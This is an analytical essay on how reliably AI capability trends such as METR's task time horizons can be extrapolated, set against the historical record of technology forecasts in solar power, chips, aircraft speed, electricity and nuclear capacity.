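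The curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Longer tasks in that stretch are barely harder for AI systems than shorter ones, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour ones.

To test whether the bend also improved predictions on data not used to fit it, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their two models were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the new estimates for some of these systems fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

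They do not dispute the exponential growth. Release dates play no part in fitting the success curves, so the method does not force the horizons to follow a trend over time. When they plotted each system's estimated ability directly, without converting it to minutes, the chart was almost identical to METR's. METR may therefore have tracked ability quite well but been less accurate in converting it to minutes.

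The lines that start in 2023 and 2024 both begin with systems whose horizons were a few minutes, so the flat stretch, where horizons are easier to lengthen, could explain part of their faster doubling times. It can't explain all of the difference, because the horizon also rose quickly above the flat stretch, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months.

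Gregory Lewis makes a more general objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. To say whether AI is improving exponentially, one would need a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. No measure of AI capability works like that. This is a good reason not to conclude from the chart that "ability doubles every four months". A forecaster who wants to know when AI will complete month-long tasks doesn't need such a scale, but does need the relation between task length and difficulty to continue beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it must, and it may become flat or steep again.

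### Tidy tasks and a small group of engineers

Witkin argues that the chart provides almost no information about AI's effect on real work. Much of his evidence comes from METR, which listed five ways in which its tasks differ from real ones: a program can score them, they involve no other agents, they rarely limit resources, a single mistake seldom does much harm, and their environment changes only when the AI system acts on it. METR also rated tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors. On the messier half, no model in the 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline finding.

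Kwa and colleagues answered part of this by showing that success rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of their tasks. Messiness would then lower the curve without changing its slope. But even the messier half was scored automatically, so the comparison can't cover the messiest work. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a programmer's discussion of the paper, mentions a METR follow-up on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software. The follow-up found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written repairs that had passed the automatic tests.

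His other main objection is to the human completion times. METR's staff recruited 140 engineers mainly through their own professional network. The times for the 97 software tasks in the first suite came from 286 successful attempts, about three per task. METR paid the engineers by the hour, so slower work earned more, but it also offered bonuses that gave them a reason to work quickly. By Witkin's description, the fastest person on a task received extra pay equal to the full hourly rate for the average time everyone had spent on it.

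Errors in the human times affect the level of the series much more than its slope. If every recorded time were three times the true time, every horizon would also be three times too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. The slope changes only if the error grows with task length. Suppose the recorded times are accurate for one-minute tasks, but the error grows gradually until they are twice the true times for 16-hour tasks. A measured doubling time of 131 days would then correspond to a true one of about 146 days. For the true doubling time to be 197 days, the recorded times for 16-hour tasks would have to be ten times the true times. An error that large is possible because many of the long times are estimates, but Witkin offers no evidence of one.

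He also points out that METR drew its software tasks from a collection in which about a third of the tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. This could distort the slope, because newer models have had more chances to memorise the answers.

METR's own claims have been modest. In a summary published with the paper, METR (2025) wrote that AI systems could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's, and that it was unclear how the trend corresponded to real-world impact. The journalist Derek Thompson quoted Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, as saying, "There are a bunch of ways that people are reading too much into the ..."

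### The 50% bar

After the Mythos result, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He argued that reliability has been the main weakness of generative AI, and that a chart based on a 50% threshold doesn't address it. The suite had run out of hard enough tasks only at that threshold, and still had plenty for thresholds of 80% or 95%. He added that the chart covers only software, so a system with a 16-hour horizon on it may still be unable to watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly.

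He is right that many employers would have little use for a worker who fails every second task. METR also publishes the 80% series, which is lower but has grown at a similar pace. Requiring 80% success therefore delays when models reach a given horizon, but so far it hasn't changed the trend much. With a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of 131 days, the delay is about ten months.

Horizons at much higher success rates are hard to measure. METR's original curve for Claude Opus 4.5, extended to a 99% success rate, gives a horizon of about seven seconds. The formula is probably wrong at success rates that high, and correcting it would take hundreds of attempts on short tasks whose instructions and scorers almost never contain a mistake.

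To a large extent, a system at its 50% horizon can do some tasks of that length dependably and can't do others at all, rather than having an even chance at each. If the runs were independent, METR's model would predict that about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts by one system at one task would be all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. Such a system is more useful than one that fails at random, provided that the user can learn which tasks it can do.

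### Work inside OpenAI and Google

Companies that use their own AI systems for research can see how often those systems succeed on work that nobody designed as a test. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares such figures with METR's. He finds that AI handles tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the AI's tools.

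For the other side of the comparison, he used the ECI to estimate horizons for models that METR had not measured, with a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. This gives about 6 hours for Google, 41 times its figure, and about 9 hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure. The last 80% horizon METR measured was 4 hours, for Mythos, so a little over half of OpenAI's 9 hours is extrapolation, though models did improve after Mythos.

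Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check over a longer period. It estimates the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own, grouped by how long the work would take a person. The lower two rows of the table come from fitting METR's formula to each month's two success rates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two time bands.

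| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The in-house horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's series. The horizon at 80% success barely grew, which supports Naam. But the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest task in either band, so they are much less certain than the 50% horizons. Together, the two trends suggest that agents became much better at long tasks but kept failing some short ones, which would happen if a fixed share of requests were unclear or impossible.

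The companies and METR also use the word "task" differently. METR times engineers who are new to a problem, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster. Dividing his gaps by ten would reduce them to about three and four. METR counts a task as done when it passes a scorer, while OpenAI estimates success on the work its researchers chose to give its agents. That choice may have changed as the agents improved, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the release. If researchers began to delegate harder work, success at a given length would understate the agents' progress. Google published figures for only one period, so they can't be used to estimate growth.

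The in-house data are nevertheless more relevant to forecasting automated research, and they suggest that task length predicts difficulty less well for in-house work than on METR's suite. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Unless those kinds of work also differ greatly in length, a single horizon in hours leaves out much of what the agents can and can't do.

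## How long technology trends last, and how far ahead they can be trusted

The growth rates of training compute, the ECI and task horizons describe the past. Forecasting from them assumes that the trends will continue. A close fit is no evidence for that, because the data up to today would look the same whether growth stops next year or in 2050. A forecaster can defend the assumption by explaining what drives a trend and showing that the driver will last, as Epoch AI tries to do for money, chips and power. A forecaster can also take an outside view and argue that if most technologies that improved along a similar curve stayed on it, the curve deserves some trust even when nobody fully understands it.

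### Tests on dozens of technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production figures for each of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, beer and solar power. They then tested a formula by hindcasting, which means they fitted it to the data up to some past year and compared its forecasts with what happened next. They repeated this from every possible starting year to see how well someone using the formula would have done.

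They compared six formulas. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

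The two laws did about equally well because production also grew exponentially in almost every case. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 10% a year, and their production used to double about every three years, so the price fell by about 27% with each doubling. As long as doublings take three years, forecasts based on time and forecasts based on production give the same result. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly better, and the two laws' forecasts were usually wrong in the same direction.

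Moore's law and Wright's law would give different predictions if production stopped growing exponentially. Moore's would still predict a 10% fall in cost every year, while Wright's would predict smaller and smaller falls, because each doubling of cumulative production would take longer than the last. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to say which law would predict better. AI forecasters have the same problem, because training compute has also grown roughly exponentially so far.

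The forecast errors were moderate for the first decade and large after that. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of more than a factor of five.

### The error of a random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how such errors should grow. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

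*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

The drift *μ* is the average change per year, and *n* is a random shock with a typical size of *s*. The effect of each shock is permanent. If a silicon shortage raises the price of solar modules by 20%, the forecaster expects later prices to fall at the old rate from that higher level.

To forecast *t* years ahead, the forecaster averages the last *m* yearly changes to estimate the drift, then applies that rate *t* times. Over those years, *t* new shocks add up, which contributes *s*²*t* to the expected squared error. The estimated drift is also wrong by about *s*/√*m*, and because the forecaster repeats that mistake every year, it contributes *s*²*t*²/*m*. The total is

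expected squared error = *s*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

The modern series for language models go back to about 2019, which gives seven yearly steps. With *m* = 7, the typical forecast error (the square root of this expression) is 1.07*s* one year ahead and 3.7*s* seven years ahead.

| Years ahead | Typical error, independent shocks | Typical error, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07*s* | 1.06*s* |
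| 3 | 2.1*s* | 2.6*s* |
| 7 | 3.7*s* | 4.9*s* |
| 14 | 6.5*s* | 8.6*s* |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the forecast horizon about as predicted, though forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic. The squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce, apparently because a bad year tends to follow another bad year. The last column of the table uses the correlation that best matched their results. Both columns assume that the forecaster knows *s*. Estimating it from seven changes multiplies the squared error by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), or 1.5, which makes every typical error in the table 22% larger.

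Faster trends were noisier. Across the 53 technologies, *s* was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. METR's time horizon has grown 3.6-fold a year since 2019, a rate of 1.28 in natural logarithms, so a technology improving that fast would have an *s* of about 1. A seven-year forecast would then predict about 8,000-fold growth, with a typical error of a factor of 40 in either direction. At this pace, that error equals about three years of growth, or nearly four if the shocks are correlated. The comparison is loose, because METR measures ability rather than cost, and the fastest technology in the dataset, DNA sequencing, improved only 2.3-fold a year. Still, it suggests that a date seven years away should have a margin of at least three years on each side, even if the trend doesn't break.

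Farmer and Lafond also found that forecasts based on longer records were more accurate. This was true for records of up to 35 yearly changes, though only five technologies had records that long. By that evidence, the growth rate in METR's data since 2019 should be a better guide than the much faster rate since 2024. But a longer record helps only if the underlying rate is constant, and recent models have been above the longer trend line.

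### Trends that never entered the data

The formula makes strong assumptions: every technology follows the same kind of random process, each technology's drift stays constant, and very large shocks are rare. Some of the 53 series changed direction, and the measured errors include the effects of those changes. Farmer and Lafond concluded that such changes were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Their conclusion applies to the technologies in the dataset, which are not a random sample.

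Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find, provided that a series had at least ten years without a gap. That rule would exclude most products that improved for four years and then disappeared. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, corn and nuclear power. That makes sense in a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster halfway through a series can't know whether it will qualify. Of the remaining 53, 39 were chemicals and metals. Much of the chemical data came from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so those series stop just before the 1973 oil crisis made plastics and solvents more expensive to produce.

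In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who used to run MIT's AI laboratory, describes a trend that ended early. An iPod costing $400 or less held 10 gigabytes in 2002, 20 in 2003, 40 in 2004, 80 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. Brooks used to show these figures to the laboratory's sponsors and ask what people would do with so much memory in a few years. Storage had grown 16-fold in five years. At that pace it would have reached about 41,000 gigabytes by 2017 (Brooks gets 160,000 by assuming a doubling every year), but the iPhone with the most storage that year held 256.

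Farmer and Lafond's simple formula would have given no warning of how wrong that ten-year forecast would be. The series was so smooth that the formula, with an interpolated value for 2005, puts the forecast's typical error at slightly less than a factor of three. The actual error was a factor of 160. The trend stopped when the devices could hold everything that a reasonable person wanted to carry around, and a forecaster could not have worked out from the five data points when that would happen.

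### Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling

Two trends that move together for decades can also separate. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out why smaller transistors could also be faster without overheating. Moore revised his forecast in 1975 to a doubling every two years.

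A transistor's power use is proportional to *C* × *V*² × *f*, where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it has to move at a given voltage), *V* is the voltage and *f* is how often it switches. If a manufacturer shrinks every dimension to 0.7 times its old length, each transistor takes up about half the area, its capacitance falls to 0.7 times the old value, and it can switch 1/0.7 times as often. If the voltage also falls to 0.7 times its old value, the power per transistor is multiplied by 0.7 × 0.7² / 0.7, or about half. Since power and area both halve, each square millimetre gives off as much heat as before.

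Dennard scaling ended between about 2005 and 2007. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains that engineers had trouble lowering the voltage below 1 volt, and that the insulating layer in each transistor leaked current once it was less than seven atoms thick. If the voltage stays constant, a transistor with the same shrinkage and speed-up uses as much power as before in half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock speeds. Desktop processors had gone from about 33 million cycles a second in 1990 to a billion in 2000. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected 30 billion by 2010, but processors reached only about three billion.

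Transistors kept shrinking because manufacturers redesigned the leaking layer with a new material in 2007. The Shape of Code dates a slowdown in shrinking to about 2014, and mentions that some people say Moore's law ended in 2010, while Intel still promotes it. A forecaster in 2000 could have been right about the number of transistors in 2010 and badly wrong about how fast an ordinary program would run on them. To use the extra transistors, programmers had to divide their programs' work among many processors. Neural network computations are easy to divide this way, which is one reason the compute available for AI kept growing.

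Related measures of AI progress may also stop moving together. If OpenAI's graph is right, the loss of its base models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the ECI kept rising. A forecaster in 2023 would have had little reason to think it mattered which trend they extended.

### Solar forecasts that kept predicting a slowdown

Forecasters also make the opposite mistake of underestimating growth. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected 244 gigawatts by 2030, which implies growth of about 12% a year. Capacity passed that level in 2016, after growing by about 40% a year.

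In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander charts successive editions of the agency's World Energy Outlook against the amount of solar power actually built. In each edition, the agency forecast that yearly construction would soon level off or even decline, and each time it kept growing. He compares this with the United Nations' repeated forecasts that steep declines in birth rates would flatten, and with an S-curve fitted to METR's time horizons in early 2026, which the next model exceeded.

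The IEA can answer that its scenarios assume only certain government policies and are not meant as predictions. But many people used them that way, and a method that misses in the same direction year after year should have been corrected. Farmer and Lafond used no knowledge of energy policy and did better on the related question of price. In 2013 a solar module cost $0.82 per watt, and extending the 10% yearly decline gives about $0.27 for 2024. By then Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for around $0.10 per watt, or $0.07 in 2013 dollars. The forecast was again much too pessimistic, though the actual price fell within their model's 95% range.

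Alexander chose his examples because the trends in them continued, so they can't show how often predictions of a slowdown are wrong. The shrinking of transistor gates, by contrast, did fall behind its old pace, so the semiconductor industry postponed its targets for gate length in editions of its roadmap published between 2005 and 2013, first by three years and then by five.

### How S-curves add up to an exponential

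Alexander objects to the slogan "All exponentials eventually become sigmoids" (S-curves), though he accepts that it is true. Any one method improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all as it nears its limits. Exponential improvement can last a long time only if a better method takes over each time, as jets took over from propellers.

Suppose that four methods have ceilings of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of performance, that total performance is the sum of their contributions, and that each method reaches half its ceiling ten years after the one before. If each rises steeply, the total is 0.5 when the first method is halfway up, 6 when the second is, 61 when the third is and 611 when the fourth is. Measured once a decade, performance grows about tenfold each time, which is close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart. If nobody invents the fourth method, performance ten years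 after reaching 61 is 111 instead of 611, and it stays there.

A forecaster at 61 can't tell these two futures apart, because the fourth method contributes less than a thousandth of the total at that point, even if somebody is already working on it. Growth will slow as the third method nears its ceiling, but it also slowed near the ceilings of the first two, just before their successors took off. Whether the line continues depends on whether a successor is coming, which the forecaster has to judge from the research rather than from the curve.

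AI has recently been through one such change, when progress on the ECI sped up with the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024.

### For and against trusting the line

The best-known case for trusting AI trends is *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He expected effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, as much as he thought it had grown between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He advised readers to "trust the trendline" because, although individual discoveries look random and some obstacle always seems impossible to overcome, the discoveries add up to a straight line over several years. On ImageNet, the image-recognition test, the compute needed for a given score fell about threefold a year from 2012 to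 2021.

He also described how sceptics had misjudged particular obstacles. When researchers released MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of them. Its creators thought the field would need new algorithms, not just larger models. A year later the best models solved half, far more than professional forecasters had expected, and by 2024 they solved over 90%.

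Alexander's argument relies less on any particular mechanism. If you know nothing about a process except how long it has lasted, he says, you should expect it to last about as long again, a rule known as Lindy's law. If you come across a process at a random moment in its life, and it is *a* years old, the chance that it will last at least *t* more years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). He dates the present era of AI scaling to 2019, so by this rule the trend has a 50% chance of surviving another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two. On this argument, anyone who expects it to end sooner needs a model of AI progress that explains why.

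This is a fair reply to people who only repeat the slogan, which gives no date. But it is a weak forecast, because the answer depends on when we think the trend started. Counting from 2012, when deep learning took off, the chance of the trend ending within two years is one in eight. Counting from the first reasoning models, it is one in two. The rule also assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. That is doubtful, because people tend to write about a trend once it has become spectacular, which may be late. Still, the rule would have given the iPod trend an even chance in 2007 of lasting until 2012, which is more sensible than what people would have expected from its smooth data.

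Brooks puts the burden of proof on people who extrapolate, and calls their error "exponentialism". Exponential growth ends when it meets a physical limit, as with clock speeds, or when the economic reason to continue disappears, as with iPods. A contributor to the online discussion *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* makes a similar point with a car. A driver who only extrapolates the car's acceleration will conclude that it will pass the speed of light, but can avoid this mistake by thinking about what makes the car move.

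Brooks went further and said that the success of deep learning had been 30 years in the making and was "an isolated event". He allowed that there might be more such events, but said no law determines how often they occur. His claim that the event was isolated has held up poorly, since AI systems have improved almost continuously in the nine years since he wrote it. His claim about frequency is harder to dismiss, because luck tends to average out over many small improvements, like those behind Aschenbrenner's straight line on ImageNet, but not over the few large changes that replace one way of building models with another.

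Aschenbrenner acknowledged in 2024 that developers were running out of internet text, and that without something new they would reach a plateau "despite the massive investments". He bet that they would find something, partly because people learn much more from a single textbook than models do. Reasoning models appeared three months later. By a rough count, they were the third large change in twelve years, after the image-recognition network of 2012 and the transformer of 2017. Two gaps, of five and seven years, are too few to estimate when the next change will come.

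## Transport and energy trends that broke after about 1970

Transport and energy forecasters in 1970 had longer and better-measured data series than AI forecasters have today. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903. Americans had doubled their use of electricity about every ten years since the Second World War, and the nuclear industry expected to supply much of the next few doublings. These trends broke over the following decade or so, long enough ago that the reasons they broke are fairly clear.

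### Aircraft speed

The table compares the official speed record with the approximate cruising speed of airliners in service. The figure for the 747 comes from a joint study by the US Department of Defense, NASA and the Department of Transportation.

| Year | Speed record (mph) | Airliner cruising speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 127 | none in service |
| 1936 | 441 | 190 (Douglas DC-3) |
| 1946 | 616 | 300 (Lockheed Constellation) |
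| 1958 | 1,404 | 570 (Boeing 707) |
| 1976 | 2,193 | 580 (Boeing 747), 1,350 (Concorde) |
| 2026 | 2,193 | 560 (Boeing 787) |

Airspeed records rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1955, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, which relies on an unverified Wikipedia list. In 1956 a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, beat the record by about 310 mph, or 19 years of progress at the earlier rate. From then until 1965, records rose by 129 mph a year. They rose only a little further by 1976, when the SR-71, an American spy plane, set the record that still stands.

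Extending the 1956–1965 trend to 2026 gives nearly 10,000 mph. Leaving out those years and extending the older trend gives about 1,960 mph, within 11% of the actual record. That close match is luck, because the older trend gave only 1,160 mph for 1976, just over half the record.

In 1953, according to Damien Broderick's *The Spike* (1997), the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the top speeds of vehicles and found that the curve reached orbital speed within about four years. Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957. The story is secondhand, but if it is accurate, the forecast was remarkably good. The trend broke soon afterward. Apollo 10's crew reached almost 25,000 mph in 1969, and no crew has gone much faster since.

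Ralph Lenz, an Air Force forecaster, used a different method in the early 1960s. He noticed that transport aircraft reached each speed some years after combat aircraft, so the speeds of current fighters could be used to predict those of future airliners. Fighters had been supersonic since the early 1950s. Goodmanson and Romberg of Boeing expected supersonic aircraft to carry most long-haul traffic (*Trends in Commercial Air Transport*, 1962).

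Airliner cruising speed tripled in the 22 years between the DC-3 and the 707, doubling about every 14 years. Extending that trend from 1958 gives 1,400 mph for 1976, the year Concorde entered service at 1,350 mph. The forecast would have been nearly right for the fastest airliner, but the speed at which most passengers flew had stayed flat since the first jets. After Concorde retired in 2003, the fastest airliners in service again flew at about the speed most passengers did.

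Several causes ended the climb. One was heat. Air that comes to rest against an aircraft's nose warms to

*T* = *T*₀ × (1 + 0.2*M*²)

where *T*₀ is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and *M* is the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At cruising altitude *T*₀ is about 217 kelvins, or −56°C. At Mach 2, the nose reaches about 117°C, which suitable aluminium alloys can withstand for years. At Mach 3 it reaches 334°C, and the SR-71's designers had to build it mostly from titanium.

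Cost mattered more for airlines. Drag rises sharply near the speed of sound, and Concorde used roughly as much fuel to cross the Atlantic as a 747, which had four times as many seats. The price of oil quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, and only the British and French national airlines bought Concorde.

Each increase in speed also saved passengers less time. London to New York is about 3,450 miles. If we ignore wind and the time spent climbing and landing, going from 300 to 570 mph saves 5.4 hours, going from 570 to 1,350 mph saves 3.5 hours, and going from 1,350 to 2,700 mph would save only 1.3 hours.

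Regulation closed many of the remaining routes to supersonic airliners. In 1964 the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months to test how people would react to sonic booms, and about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them. Congress stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land. Air forces also had less reason to pursue speed, because missiles could shoot down fast bombers and satellites could take many of the photographs that spy planes had taken.

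Engineers had identified most of the problems with supersonic airliners in advance. Goodmanson and Romberg's list included economics and the sonic boom. In 1961 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What About a Mach 3 Transport* explained that the short, swept wings an airliner needs at Mach 3 work badly at low speed, so it would have to land and take off faster than airlines and airports wanted. The Swedish aeronautical engineer Bo Lundberg argued around the same time that the boom and the cost would make supersonic airliners a mistake. The optimists knew about these difficulties but expected engineers to overcome them, as they had earlier ones.

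There was no such warning in the speed records, which rose fastest in the last decade before they levelled off. Eight years after the last record was set, Murthy and Staib (1984) were still comparing eight models for forecasting the maximum speed of aeroplanes.

### Electricity and total energy use

US electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s. If it had gone on growing at that rate from 1973 to 2000, it would have increased by a factor of

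1.07²⁷ ≈ 6.2

American power stations generated about 1.86 trillion kilowatt-hours in 1973. If output had kept growing at its earlier rate of about 7% a year, it would have reached 11.6 trillion in 2000. It reached only 3.8 trillion, about a third of that, because growth slowed to about 2.7% a year.

Total energy use also broke from its trend, though less sharply because it had been growing more slowly. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), the main study of these predictions, compares forecasts of energy use in 2000 with the actual figure of 103 exajoules (EJ, or billion billion joules).

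| Forecast for 2000 | Basis | Energy use (EJ) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | trends, engineering and judgement | 141 | +37% |
| US government, 1972 | continued growth of 3.6% a year | 201 | +95% |
| US government, 1975 | the same, revised after the oil embargo | 172 | +67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | statistical model of the economy | 168 | +63% |

Two decades of data supported the 1972 forecast. Energy use had grown with the economy, and a chart of one against the other was close to a straight line. Unlike the 1972 forecast, projections made in the 1960s had been too low. According to the magazine Resources, they had American energy use growing by 3% to 3.5% a year, but it grew by 4.2%, so raising the estimate to match the latest data seemed like correcting a mistake.

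In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States. Prices jumped then and again in 1979, and businesses and households found ways to use less energy for the same purposes. The economy also grew more slowly. Planners at Shell had already considered what would happen if a few oil-producing countries gained power over the market, and The New Republic's *Power-Hungry America* (1970) had warned against relying on large fuel imports. But Craig and colleagues point out that nobody could have known when the shock would come.

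High prices explain only part of the error. Hudson and Jorgenson, forecasting after the embargo, assumed that in 2000 oil would cost about $25 a barrel and electricity about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Both assumptions were about right, but their forecast of energy use was more than 60% too high. Models like theirs produce the correct figure only with prices several times higher than the real ones. The price shocks had led engineers to design better cars, furnaces and refrigerators, and governments to set efficiency standards, and people kept the improvements when energy became cheap again.

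Craig and colleagues also reproduce a government review of dozens of energy forecasts from the 1970s. Actual energy use in 2000 was at the bottom of their range. The spread of the forecasts was a poor guide to their margin of error, because the forecasters had mostly used the same history and assumed that the same relationships would hold.

Warnings of the break appeared in the efficiency of power stations, though not in electricity use itself. For decades utilities had built bigger and more efficient stations, which let them cut prices after inflation, and lower prices encouraged people to use more electricity. The average American steam power station turned about 23% of the energy in its fuel into electricity in 1949 and 32% in 1960. The figure reached 33% by 1965 and then stopped rising. One of the main reasons for falling prices had therefore disappeared eight years before the embargo,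 while electricity use was still growing at its usual rate.

Chauncey Starr, a prominent energy analyst, extrapolated the share of American energy used to generate electricity. That share had grown by 2.6% a year, which would bring it to 50% in 2000. At the same rate it would have reached 100% in 2027, so the trend had to end at some point, but Starr did not consider when. The actual share in 2000 was 33%.

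The California Energy Commission looked at which uses of electricity were growing. In the Sacramento valley, air conditioning had spread from almost no homes to nearly all of them between the 1960s and the late 1970s. A household that already has an air conditioner rarely needs a second one, so the commission concluded that growth in demand would slow, and it did. The forecast would have failed if people had cooled their homes more or bought larger ones.

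### Lovins's alternative

The physicist Amory Lovins made the same kind of argument for the whole United States. In *Energy Strategy*, Lovins (1976) reported that most official projections of the country's energy use in 2000 lay between 130 and 170 quads (137 to 179 EJ). He sketched a future with about 95 quads (100 EJ), which is within 3% of what the country used in 2000.

Lovins's first argument against the official view was about cost. In the 1960s, supplying a customer with the equivalent of one more barrel of oil a day took an investment of a few thousand dollars. He estimated that doing so with a new nuclear power station would take $200,000 to $300,000. Utilities that built such stations would have to raise prices, their customers would use less, and the utilities would then have to raise prices again to spread the cost over fewer sales. Saving a barrel a day through measures such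 as insulation and better engines usually cost under $8,000. Lovins thought such improvements could double the useful work people got from each unit of energy by the turn of the century or shortly after.

With dozens of forecasts in circulation, one was likely to land near the truth by chance, but he was largely right for the reasons he gave. Looking back after forty years in Trellis' *A trip down the soft energy path*, he reports that the energy needed per dollar of economic output had nearly halved by 2008. But he had also expected renewable energy to grow quickly. Craig and colleagues put its share in his scenario for 2000 at 26%, compared with an actual 7%. His curve was also already falling by 2000, while actual energy use had been rising by 1.7% a year since 1990, so his forecast would have looked less accurate a few years later.

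Lovins insists that his sketch described what the country could do if it chose to, not what he forecast it would do, and he blames policy for the slow start of renewables. That makes it harder to call him wrong, but it also means he deserves less credit for the match in 2000 than people often give him.

Lovins had not foreseen all of this before the embargo either. A table in the magazine Rain lists his 1972 forecast as 125 quads, 28% above the eventual figure. The table puts the "conventional wisdom" at 160 quads in that year and at about 100 by 1978. Its labels are partisan, and Hudson and Jorgenson's forecast shows that not all forecasters had lowered their forecasts. Still, many corrected most of their error within a few years as new data came in, even though the error was based on a quarter-century of earlier data.

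### Nuclear capacity

The errors were largest in nuclear power. One official forecast put US nuclear capacity in 2000 at 1,200 gigawatts (GW), but the actual figure was 98 GW. Lovins quoted projections of 450 to 800 US reactors by that year, when the country had 104. According to the environmental news site edie, the International Atomic Energy Agency predicted in 1974 that world capacity would reach 4,500 GW, but it was 343 GW in the late 1990s. The prediction is usually quoted as a forecast for 2000.

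These forecasts relied on measured trends less than they appeared to. In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission extended the growth of electricity use, for which it had decades of data, and then assumed with almost no data that reactors would supply a rising share. If the forecast of 1,200 GW assumed that electricity use would keep growing at 7% a year, overestimated demand accounts for a factor of about three in the error, and the assumed share accounts for most of the remaining factor of four. Craig and colleagues add that the commission designed its report to sell nuclear power stations, and its forecast helped persuade utilities to order them.

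By the mid-1970s, the IAEA had noted in its bulletin that delays and changing cost estimates made nuclear forecasts depend on "the optimism of the forecaster" and the date of the forecast. A chart in the IAEA Bulletin (1989) shows that the agency's own low estimate fell from 1980 to 1982 and again in 1984, 1986 and 1987. In 2007 its low projection for 2030 was 447 GW, and world capacity is still below 400 GW.

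The American boom in reactor orders ended before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, though people often blame the accident for ending it. Utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975, and they later cancelled every reactor ordered from 1974 to 1978. Electricity demand was growing more slowly, so they no longer needed as many new stations. Reactors had also failed to become cheaper as promised, and high interest rates further raised the cost of long construction projects.

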